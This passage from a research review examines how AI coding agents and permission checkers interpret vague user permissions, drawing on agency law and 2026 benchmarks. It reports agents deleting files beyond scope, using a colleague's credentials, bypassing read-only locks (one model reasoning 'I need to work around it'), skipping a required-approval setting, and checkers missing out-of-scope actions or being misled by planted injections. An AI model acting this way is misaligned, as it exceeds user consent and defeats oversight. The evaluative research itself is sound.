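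The two companies made opposite choices about what the checker reads. Codex's reviewer sees the agent's messages to the user and the relevant tool outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. It might therefore discover that `search-fix` belongs to the user, which Claude Code's classifier usually can't. However, it is also exposed to the agent's justifications and to any instructions planted in the tool outputs. Anthropic's comparison suggests that the extra material does more harm than good, but Anthropic ran it on its own classifier and a small test set, so the result may not apply to Codex.

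*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports OpenAI's evaluation of an automatic reviewer. In a sample of internal sessions from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the boundary-crossing actions that users had approved, which implies a false-block rate of about 0.9%. It denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, a miss rate of 9.7%. It also denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or send out data. That rate fell to 90.2% when the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering, though they thought most of the additional misses weren't serious.

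The difference between 9.7% and 17% doesn't show that Codex's reviewer is better than Anthropic's classifier, because OpenAI generated its overeager cases while Anthropic collected real ones, and the OpenAI post gives no sample sizes. For the 99.1% figure, OpenAI treated a user's approval as the correct answer, even though the same post says it built Auto-review partly because users approve commands they don't fully understand.

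This approach is attractive because it interrupts the user less often. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and the reviewer examined the other 720. It denied seven, and Codex found a safer alternative for four of those, so the user had to step in three times instead of 720. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands the user hadn't authorized, and they don't expect such a system ever to give firm guarantees.

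When the reviewer denies an action, the user can select it and approve it for one retry. The approval is attached to the recorded action, so nobody has to work out from a sentence which action the user meant. The reviewer still checks the retry, and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

### What OpenAI asks of the agent itself

A checker receives an action only after the agent has proposed it, so the agent's interpretation comes first. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". It instructs the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. It also sets boundaries for autonomous actions.

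The document ranks instructions by authority. Rules at the "root" level come from OpenAI, and nobody else can override them. Below those come system-level rules, also from OpenAI, and then the instructions of developers and users. The model's own earlier messages and the outputs of its tools have no authority. An agent that announced "I'll delete the remote branches too" couldn't later treat that as permission. Anthropic removes such messages before its classifier can read them, for a similar purpose.

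In March 2026, OpenAI explained that this ranking system also covers vague instructions to agents. The model should fill in missing details on its own while carefully controlling side effects. The current version of the Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions well enough to use good judgement where their instructions give no guidance, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

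In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new version of the spec with the previous one. Under the new version, the model must not get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly, and it must treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test. The principle on controlling side effects also moves from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz was sorry to see this change, but it arguably fits how people give permission, because a user who wants a side effect can now say so, much as explicit intent overrides a soft deny rule in Claude Code.

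OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec, which has no enforcement mechanism of its own. In the 2025 version, OpenAI acknowledged that its production models didn't yet fully reflect it.

### Five commercial agents from the user's side

A permission system may not work as its documentation describes. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five agents in late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. They set up each agent in a clean environment and, if it let users grant permissions, gave it access to a test Gmail account or a local folder. They assigned tasks under every available setting, then revoked the access to check whether it ended.

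ChatGPT's chat mode asked the user to approve every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking. Codex had a visible switch for Auto-review, off by default, but the switch applied to every tool in the session. In Claude Cowork, the researchers could find no way within the app to withdraw a session's access to a folder. A new session started without the access, but an old one still had it if the user went back to it.

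Michael and Roesner's most striking result came from the Claude chatbot, which let users set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking, even though the tool for doing so was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log showed that the app had marked the request as needing no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. They conclude that a model was silently reviewing actions under a setting that appeared to leave the decision to the user. Claude's explanation is weak evidence of what happened inside the app, but the log independently shows that the app skipped the approval step.

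They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July 2026, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Creating a draft sends nothing, so little harm was likely, and a user who asks for a draft presumably wants one. But the user had also chosen a setting that required approval for that action, and could avoid the automatic review only by blocking or disconnecting the tool. In Claude Code, by contrast, Anthropic explains that an explicit ask rule always brings up a prompt, even in auto mode, because the rule means the user wants to be asked.

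## Four ways in which wording leaves a permission open

An agent that infers permission from a prompt has to decide whatever the prompt leaves open. Wording can leave a permission open in four ways. People tend to call all of them ambiguity, but a fix for one often doesn't work for another.

### Ambiguity, vagueness, omission and conflict

A sentence is ambiguous if it has two or more meanings. Suppose someone tells an agent, "You can move Wednesday's meeting forward two days." Some people would take this to mean Monday and others Friday, but nobody would take it to mean Thursday. The person can remove the ambiguity by rewording the permission ("move it to Monday"). An agent that is unsure can ask one question with two possible answers.

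A sentence is vague if it has one meaning with no clear boundary. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives the example of "tall", which clearly describes height, though there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall. Permission to "answer routine emails" is also vague. An appointment reminder from a dentist is routine and a letter from a lawyer isn't, but a landlord's notice of the usual yearly rent increase could be either. Asking the user about that email settles only that email. A fixed test, such as a list of approved senders, settles every case but leaves out routine messages from anyone else. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) describes the same trade-off in the codebooks that researchers use to classify texts. A mechanical rule, such as counting a keyword, is easy to repeat but typically fails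 to capture the concept.

Some words are both ambiguous and vague. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and that borderline cases remain even after someone has settled on emotional harm.

An omission is a case that the text doesn't address. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, consider the rule "students cannot use AI for their homework" and a student who has an AI quiz her on the course material. The rule doesn't prohibit this, but it doesn't clearly permit it either. Defining "homework" more carefully may not help, because the rule doesn't address other kinds of study. The rule's writer can fix this by adding a sentence that covers quizzes specifically or sets a default, such as "anything not listed here needs a teacher's approval". A default also covers cases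 that nobody thought of, though it will sometimes give the wrong answer.

A conflict arises when two instructions call for different actions. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 controlled an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey orders unless they conflict with the First. In the prompt, a city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift. When told in a later prompt that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that holding them any longer might do more harm than good.

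The usual way to resolve conflicts between rules is to rank them. Asimov's laws are ranked, and the ranking put the couple's safety above their orders. But it couldn't settle whether locking people in a lift counts as harming them, so the First Law conflicted with itself. Settling that would have required an explicit exception, such as "never confine anyone". He et al. also mention a legal principle that when provisions adopted together truly contradict each other, neither takes effect; the equivalent for an agent would be to stop and ask.

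### Three readings of "clean up my old branches"

If "clean up" means "delete", the permission could cover 6, 10 or 13 branches: the six local branches, those plus the user's four remote ones, or all of these plus colleagues' three. The number depends on where the agent may delete branches and what "my" means.

| Where the agent may delete | "My" means branches that belong to the user | "My" means branches in the user's project |
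|---|---|---|
| Only on the user's computer | 6 | 6 |
| On the computer and the server | 10 | 13 |

The difference between 6 and 10 comes from an omission, since the request doesn't mention the server. The difference between 10 and 13 comes from an ambiguity in "my", which can express ownership, as in "my coat", or association, as in "my school". If the user adds "on this computer", the answer is 6 whatever "my" means, because no colleague's branch is there. If the user instead adds "that I created", the answer could still be 6 or 10. An agent that can ask only one question should therefore ask about the server.

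The permission also covers just the six local branches if "old" means "finished". The user has finished with those branches and merged their changes, whereas the remote ones are old in the sense that nobody has touched them for months. A user who meant "finished" and one who meant "on this computer" would both accept six deletions here, but they would disagree about deleting an unmerged local branch that nobody had touched for a year.

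"Old" is also vague. The example doesn't show this because every branch in it is either in active use or clearly abandoned, but a branch last touched five weeks ago would be a borderline case. "Clean up" could also mean archiving, in which case the request permits no deletions. And if the user's standing instructions said "never delete anything from the server", a request to clean up old branches "everywhere" would conflict with them.

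### How agency law fills gaps for human agents

The law of agency includes rules for interpreting the incomplete instructions people give one another. It covers relationships in which one person (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal) and under the principal's control. U.S. courts rely heavily on a summary of this law called the Restatement (Third) of Agency.

Section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains the central test. An agent has actual authority for an act if, when acting, the agent sincerely and reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it done. Neither the literal text nor the principal's unspoken intention is decisive.

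Actual authority can be express or implied. H2O's *Agency* (2025), part of an open-access law casebook, explains that express authority covers what the principal directed, and implied authority covers acts "necessary or incidental" to it. Someone told to drive a package across the country may therefore buy petrol at the principal's expense. If Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books, Adam may sign a purchase agreement, but not one that also waives Paul's right to a trial over the seller bullying him at school.

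Under Section 2.02, if an agent knows what the principal means by certain words, that meaning applies. For example, if a user and an assistant have always used "my branches" to mean the local ones, a permission for "my branches" does not cover branches on the server. Otherwise, the agent should interpret the words as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context, the circumstances the agent has notice of, and its duty to the principal.

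*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) illustrates the test with an employer who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m., then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had implied authority to do so, because the task was urgent, FedEx is a common choice and the employer set no limit on cost.

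An agent doesn't always have authority to do something the permission doesn't mention. In an illustration from the Restatement that H2O reproduces, Anne may endorse and deposit cheques for Pat, and believes her authority goes no further. She deposits one with a notice on the back that endorsement releases all claims against the payer. Under section 2.01, she presumably has no authority to release Pat's claims, because she doesn't believe Pat wants her to, even though Pat asked her to endorse cheques.

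The relevant wishes are those the principal has when the agent acts. DeMott, the scholar responsible for drafting the Restatement, states this in *Defining agency and its scope* (2015) as part of the agent's duty to interpret instructions faithfully. Authority can therefore end without a new instruction if circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree.

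A human assistant asked to clean up the user's old branches would have authority to delete the six local ones, but almost certainly not the three that belong to colleagues. Whether the assistant had authority to delete the user's four remote branches would depend on context, such as whether the assistant had tidied the server before. "Reasonable" is vague, so the test doesn't remove the uncertainty, but it gives the assistant factors to consider and a court a standard to apply if the assistant gets it wrong.

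### Does the test suit software?

The argument for applying the test to AI agents is that they face the same problem as people. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), a law review article, uses agency law to analyse AI agents. An earlier version (2025) argues that instructions to an AI agent will inevitably be incomplete, so the agent will have to interpret them and use discretion, as the Restatement requires of people. Simpler tests don't work well. A strictly literal test would stop the agent from reading the repository's history to find out which branches are merged, because the user never mentioned the history. A test of whether an action serves the goal would let the agent delete colleagues' branches, since that also makes the repository tidier.

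Desai and Riedl favour a more limited use of agency law, as a specification of goals to meet and harms to avoid, and look to engineering to do both. For instance, an online shop's software can refuse an order that a human buyer could only be penalised for afterwards. They don't think the law applies directly, because an agency relationship requires the agent's consent, which software can't give. Human agents also have reasons to stay within their authority, since the principal must reimburse their costs if they do, and they may lose pay or become liable for the deal if they don't. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, likewise argue that liability can't deter an AI agent, which has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose.

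Another objection is that the test depends on what the agent knows and has notice of. According to Kolt, how to establish what an AI agent "knows" is an open scientific question. Dividing the work between models makes this harder. Claude Code's classifier doesn't see the command output from which the agent learns who owns a branch, so the two models could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same request.

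It may also be unclear whose wishes count. If a developer's instructions favour speed and the user would prefer caution, "what the principal wants" has no single answer. Cheong and colleagues point out that an agent's behaviour is shaped by the user and by the companies that train the model, host it and build the agent. In *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with such companies, but that lawyers should adapt it rather than abandon it. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Lee worries that courts have no clear basis for imposing certain duties on developers.

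The objections about consent and penalties mainly concern enforcement. They don't show that the test is a poor guide to interpreting a sentence, since a company can train a model to apply it, or write it into a checker's rules, without any legal relationship. The problems of knowledge and of multiple principals do affect interpretation. Courts can allow human agents generous implied authority partly because they can make someone pay for mistakes later. A payment doesn't restore a deleted branch, which is a reason to be stricter with software than the law is with people. Claude Code's test for explicit intent permits much less than implied authority does, which seems sensible for actions that nobody can undo.

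### Five models and 56 written rules

A study by He and colleagues measured how models interpret written rules when nobody tells them how. The researchers adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023, such as "minimize existential risks for humanity". Five open models from Alibaba, Meta and Google then judged whether the AI's responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

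To find out which way the models leaned, the researchers had them judge the same conversations with no guidance, with instructions to interpret the rule broadly according to its purpose, and with instructions to interpret it narrowly according to its text. Where the broad and narrow verdicts differed, the researchers checked which one the unguided verdict matched. All five models leaned towards the broad interpretation on average, but most leaned towards the narrow one on a few rules, including one against harming or offending non-Western cultural traditions.

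This doesn't show that models interpret permissions generously. The 56 rules restrict or direct what a chatbot says, and a broad interpretation of a restriction forbids more. A model that interprets everything broadly would let an agent do more under "clean up my old branches" and less under "leave anything from the school alone".

The models also often disagreed. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was above 85%. A single dissenter is a low bar with five models, so the researchers also used entropy, which takes account of how evenly the verdicts divide. If a share p of the models judge that a response complies, the entropy is

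H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 0 when all five agree, about 0.72 when they split four to one, and about 0.97 when they split three to two.

Guidance on how to interpret the rules reduced the disagreement. For the five rules with the highest entropy, the researchers tested 12 interpretive strategies, most of them adapted from principles judges use to interpret statutes. Across 5,000 conversations, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no strategy to follow. Not every strategy helped with every rule, and only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

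Rewording the rules also helped. In a separate test on five other rules, one model applied each of the 12 strategies in turn. The researchers measured how much its verdicts varied before a second model reworded the rules and how much they varied afterward. The table shows three of the results.

| Original rule (shortened) | Entropy | Rewritten rule (shortened) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty" | 0.265 | "not promote or condone torture, slavery, cruelty" | 0.027 |
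| "respect everyone's privacy, independence, reputation" | 0.345 | "not infringe upon anyone's privacy, independence, reputation" | 0.096 |
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | 0.413 | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.033 |

Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the first two rewrites turn a duty to do something into a ban on doing the opposite. A response unrelated to torture, such as a soup recipe, complies with the new rule on torture but does nothing to "discourage and oppose" it. Part of the gain in agreement may therefore come from asking less of the chatbot. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent verdicts may still not match what the rule's author intended. For example, five models could all delete 13 branches when the user meant only six.

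Nakamura and colleagues found a similar benefit from clearer wording when people do the interpreting. They had 13 models, three doctoral students (the paper's authors) and 165 crowd workers classify texts from 14 political science studies. The models disagreed with one another most on the texts that also divided the students, and clarifying an underspecified codebook increased agreement both among the students and between the students and the models. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the wording and the texts rather than from a defect specific to models. Showing a permission to several models and seeing where they differ may therefore be an easy way to check it.

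### Measuring openness by disagreement over cases

Dong and colleagues have developed a more systematic version of this check. Their measure, DELTA, scores a rule by how much people would disagree about what it means in concrete cases:

1. Collect some cases to which the rule might apply, and a varied group of raters.
2. Ask each rater whether the rule permits the case and, separately, whether it prohibits it.
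3. Combine the two answers into a number x, which is 1 for "permits", 0 for "prohibits" and 0.5 if the rater gives the same answer to both questions.
4. Average x over the raters to get x̄, and calculate the disagreement for that case as d = 4x̄(1 − x̄).
5. Average d over all the cases.

Suppose ten programmers rate "clean up my old branches". All ten say it permits deleting a merged local branch, so d = 0. Six say it permits deleting one of the user's stale remote branches and four say it prohibits this, so d = 0.96. Only one says it permits deleting a colleague's branch, so d = 0.36. The request scores 0.44 overall. "Delete the merged branches on my computer, and nothing else" would presumably score close to 0.

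The measure also detects omissions. If all ten raters say that a rule neither permits nor prohibits something, x̄ is 0.5 and d is 1, even though the raters agree. An even split between "permits" and "prohibits" gives the same score, but the calculation can separate raters' own indecision from differences between them. It can therefore distinguish a rule that doesn't address something from one that raters interpret differently.

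Recruiting raters for every rule would be expensive, so the researchers also had language models invent the cases and act as the raters. They compared the models' scores with the judgements of US adults on 20 university speech policies and 20 real campus controversies, with 30 people rating each policy. The simulated and human scores had a moderate rank correlation of 0.48, and the comparison covered only campus speech. The scores are also relative, so they can be used to compare two wordings on the same cases but not to show that a wording is clear enough in general.

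Simply asking a model how ambiguous a policy was worked much less well. To expose this weakness, the researchers built a set of policies whose decisive-sounding wording divided the raters. The model's ratings ranked these policies in nearly the reverse of the DELTA order. Because the set was built for this purpose, it doesn't show how often the problem arises, but the result is a reason for caution about tools that have an AI flag ambiguous permissions, as one of Claude Code's commands does, without testing the wording on cases.

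### Models that settle open terms silently

An agent in the middle of a task usually chooses one interpretation and carries on. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model settles on one of a word's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the discussion people would normally use to decide between them. In 2023, for example, a new law required an Iowa school district to remove library books depicting "sex acts", and the district used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand.

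People and institutions also routinely settle open terms, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models differ in three ways. A model applies the same tendencies across an enormous number of questions. Users are more likely to treat its polished answer as final than as one opinion to weigh. And institutions usually have identifiable decision-makers and procedures for appeal, which a model's answer typically lacks. A model may also replace the user's criteria with its own and present the result as neutral. The paper gives examples of this but doesn't measure how often it happens, and it acknowledges that models often have to choose a single meaning to be useful.

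The argument applies best to rules that govern many people. If a company lets its agents open customer records for "legitimate business needs", the model's interpretation of that phrase becomes the company's practice, though nobody at the company chose it. With a personal request, the user often has one meaning in mind and no public debate is needed, but if the model chooses the meaning, the user loses the chance to correct a mistake.

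Agency law lets a human assistant fill gaps without asking, but it also requires disclosure. Under a section of the Restatement that Kolt quotes, agents must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts they know the principal would want to know. An AI agent could similarly list the branches it intends to delete before deleting any. A user who meant six branches but sees 13 listed can then stop the agent, if they read the list.

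## How AI agents and their checkers read an unclear permission

An agent that is unsure which branches a user means could list them and wait for an answer. Experiments from 2026 measured how often agents go ahead instead. In some, researchers gave agents harmless requests that left a detail open and recorded what the agents changed. In others, they recorded which of an agent's actions a permission checker approved. The studies define "out of scope" differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

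### Removing the sentence that states the scope

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverEager-Bench, a set of 500 scenarios in which an agent can finish a harmless task without touching anything else. In one, a user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two files are rubbish and two belong to the project. The fifth, `.env.old`, holds the only copy of the login details for a live system. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five, whereas a cautious agent would have deleted the rubbish and asked about the rest.

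For each scenario, the researchers listed "traps", or actions they had ruled out in advance, and counted a run as overeager if the agent took at least one. They tested four coding agents with six models in various combinations, about 7,500 runs in all.

A separate test used two versions of the prompt for each of 76 scenarios. The versions were identical except that one included a block of text stating the scope of the user's consent. The table shows how often Claude Code was overeager with each of three models.

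| Model running in Claude Code | Scope stated | Scope statement removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The paper's headline figure, which rose from 0.0% to 17.1%, is for GLM-4.6, which isn't an Anthropic model. With Sonnet 4.6, the figure rose from 3.9% to 15.8%.

The effect was much smaller in the main set of 500 scenarios, where the researchers also varied the prompt's style, the files and the traps. With GLM-4.6, Claude Code was overeager in 14.4% of scenarios with no scope statement and 11.8% of those with an explicit one. A rough 95% confidence interval for the 2.6-point difference runs from about −5 to +10 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Qu and colleagues picked the 76 paired scenarios by hand, and they describe the larger effect in those pairs as an upper bound.

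The choice of product made more difference than the choice of model. Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Google's Gemini CLI, 5.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source agent. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than Claude Code across the three models that every product ran, so its low rate didn't come from doing less. The researchers attribute the rate to OpenHands stopping to ask whether to continue, but it is the only product in the study that works this way. They had switched off interactive confirmation in every product, so formal approval prompts can't explain the difference, though something else in how OpenHands directs the model might.

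Two people also labelled 50 of the runs. The automatic rules had flagged 25 of them as overeager, and the human labels matched 19 of those flags. All six disagreements involved one type of scenario, so the published rates are probably somewhat too high.

### An unclear target matters more than high stakes

OverEager-Bench mostly shows whether agents overstep. Ji and colleagues designed UnderSpecBench to show which missing detail makes them do it. It contains 69 families of tasks, such as deleting a stale branch or silencing an alert, each based on a documented incident, vulnerability or tool behaviour. For each family, the researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction and derived 31 others from it. Together, these cover every combination of four levels of clarity about the action, four about the target, and two levels of stakes, for a total of 2,208 prompts across all families.

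Researchers tested five combinations of agent and model with approval prompts turned off. They counted a boundary as crossed if the agent changed something outside their list of intended objects, or did something broader or more destructive than the task required. This happened in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted, and in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, including those in which the agent asked a question or stopped.

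The two measures can rank agents differently. OpenCode, an open-source agent running DeepSeek V4, had the lowest rate counting only runs in which the agent acted, but the highest rate across all runs, because it acted in 83% of them.

| What the researchers varied | Runs in which the agent acted | Share of those runs with the right action and nothing more |
|---|---|---|
| Intended action, from clearest to least clear | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% |
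| Target, from clearest to least clear | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% |
| Stakes, from a contained system to a shared live one | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% |

The fall to 8.6% is unsurprising because, at the least clear level, the instruction uses a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects, so an agent that acts can be right only by luck. The share of those runs in which agents still acted, 59.5%, is more informative.

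The agents asked more questions as the target became less clear, but barely more as the potential damage grew. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent can ask something specific about a missing target, but not about danger. The test may understate agents' caution, because only the wording changed between the two levels of stakes. An agent that inspected the system would have found the same environment at both levels.

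How often agents asked questions depended on both the model and the product. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 44.5% of runs in Claude Code, while DeepSeek V4 asked in 1.7% of runs in OpenCode. One OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but 10.5% in OpenCode. None of the models was among the strongest available by late 2026, so the exact rates may be out of date.

### Continuing real coding sessions

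Test scenarios tend to look artificial, and capable models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tried to avoid this by starting from 100 real sessions in a public collection of people's conversations with coding agents. They cut each session off partway through. The model under test then played the agent, while a second model, the auditor, wrote the user's next messages and the results of the agent's tool calls, steering each session towards one of three situations.

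With three models, three situations and 100 sessions, there were 900 audits. A judge model scored only what happened after the cut:

- **Questions only.** The user asks "how" and "why" questions and never requests a change. The models edited files anyway in 6% to 31% of sessions, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did so most often.
- **A colleague's credentials.** The user's own login fails, and a colleague's working login sits in a nearby file. The models used it in 1% to 6% of sessions. In some sessions they never came across it, so the rate among those that did would be higher.
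- **A locked file.** The task requires editing a file that turns out to be read-only. The models unlocked it or got around the lock in 87% to 94% of sessions.

The continuations seemed realistic. When a judge model compared transcripts with other real sessions, it picked the continuations as more realistic 42% of the time, the original sessions 43%, and scenarios an auditor had invented from scratch 29%. But the auditor and judge came from the same model family as DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the tested models. A human reviewer also disagreed with the judge on three of ten audits in the questions-only situation, because the agent had edited only comments or documentation, which is out of scope only if "edit nothing" covers them.

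The locked file is the most useful case for prose permissions because the lock's meaning is unclear. Somebody may want the file left alone, or the lock may be a faulty setting that the user would be glad to have fixed. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the 100 sessions with a rule in the project's instructions against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra stopped doing either, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 sessions. In one, it acknowledged the rule and then reasoned, "I need to work around it."

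For two of the three models, most of the behaviour came from a missing rule, and adding one sentence fixed it. Clearer wording can't help much with Kimi K3's remaining violations, because the model understood the limit and looked for a way past it.

### Miss rates and false-block rates

A permission checker is supposed to catch such actions before they run. It can make two kinds of mistake, and each has its own rate:

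miss rate = out-of-scope actions approved ÷ all out-of-scope actions

false-block rate = authorised actions blocked ÷ all authorised actions

The miss rate and the false-block rate mean little on their own. A checker that blocks everything has a miss rate of 0% and a false-block rate of 100%. A checker that blocks 30% of actions at random will miss about 70% of the out-of-scope ones and block about 30% of the authorised ones. The two rates add up to about 100% for any checker that guesses at random, so a useful checker's total must be well below 100%.

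*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the UnderSpecBench researchers, tested Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a classifier to check the agent's actions. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests in which the user's goal is clear but the targets, the possible damage or the level of risk are not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 36.8% never reached the classifier, because auto mode approves most edits to project files without it. Among the 160 actions it checked, the classifier missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed, which is no better than random guessing. When the actions that bypassed the classifier are included, auto mode missed 81.0% of those it should have blocked.

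Anthropic's evaluation found a 17% miss rate on real overeager actions. The two results are compatible because AmPermBench consists entirely of deliberately unclear requests.

### Three checkers on the same requests

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, extended this test to Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Each agent attempted the 128 AmPermBench tasks, which involve cancelling computing jobs, restarting services, and deleting branches and leftover files. Each also attempted 244 tasks containing planted instructions, for a total of 1,116 runs. AmPermBench lists the objects that each of its tasks may change, and the researchers counted an action as out of scope if it targeted anything else.

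Claude Code's agent proposed 76 actions on the AmPermBench tasks, of which 52 were authorised and 24 were out of scope. Its checker approved 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions, a miss rate of 54%, and blocked 19 of the 52 authorised ones, a false-block rate of 37%. The two rates add up to 91%, only slightly better than the 100% expected from random guessing. Out-of-scope actions made up 32% of those proposed and 28% of the 46 that the checker approved.

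| Product | Miss rate | False-block rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 91% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 103% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 111% |

None of the three did significantly better than chance at separating the two kinds of action. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval for Claude Code's miss rate is wide, from about 35% to 72%. The table also can't be used to rank the products, because each checker judged its own agent's proposals. Results also varied between runs. When Yang and colleagues sent the same 24 actions to Claude Code's checker twice more, it missed 10 one time and 16 the other.

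Stronger models didn't solve the problem. A stronger OpenAI model missed 82 of Codex's 84 out-of-scope actions, while the default model missed 77. Claude Opus 5.5 cut Claude Code's misses from 10 to 1, but only because it refused every request that reached the second stage, and the program treats a refusal as a block. False blocks on the tasks with planted instructions rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

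More information about the targets didn't help overall either. The researchers had nine models judge the same actions using the same procedure. The models missed 58% of out-of-scope actions when they saw only the request and the agent's commands. They missed 62% when they also saw the results of earlier commands, and 59% when they saw each target's owner and status as well.

### The rule that nobody had written down

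Extra information made so little difference because the models usually had no stated rule to apply it to. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule they broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, for example, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. The benchmark permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. Even with the information that a file belongs to somebody else, a checker has no stated reason to block its deletion.

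Yang and colleagues then added a scope statement to each request. For one task, the statement allowed the agent to delete only files in the development area that belonged to both Alex and the login component. The statements gave conditions rather than listing individual objects. For branches, they specified whether the branches were local or remote, who owned them, and which were protected. The user with 20 branches could also limit the request to their own branches on this computer.

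The researchers submitted the recorded actions to the checkers again, with and without the statements.

| Product | Miss rate without → with statement | False-block rate without → with statement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% (two runs) | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The paper's abstract gives these miss rates for the 132 actions that broke an unstated rule, but its table counts all 143. With either count, misses and false blocks both fell in every product, although the drop in Codex's false blocks could be due to chance.

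The statements affected the agents themselves even more. When all three repeated the 128 tasks with the statements included, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Without the statements, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's had ended with out-of-scope changes. Claude Code also left the system in exactly the right state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%, so it didn't avoid mistakes simply by doing less.

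Information about the targets became useful once the rule was stated. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so a checker that knows the user wants only their own jobs cancelled must still find out whose job it is. Under the common procedure, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when they had the rule but not the command results, and 4% when they had both. Anthropic chose to keep tool results from its classifier, but such results may be more useful when the user has stated a clear rule. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether instructions planted in the command results would mislead the checkers.

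Codex's remaining misses happened instead because its checker approved some actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but only medium-risk. The checker rates how well the user authorised an action and, separately, how risky the action is. In one run with scope statements, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the action seemed small or reversible.

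### If nobody said so, was it out of scope?

One could object that a checker can't "miss" a violation of a rule that nobody stated. On this view, a user who asks an agent to delete old files for certain tickets has permitted it to delete all of them, including colleagues' files, and the benchmark's designers should have stated any narrower limit they intended.

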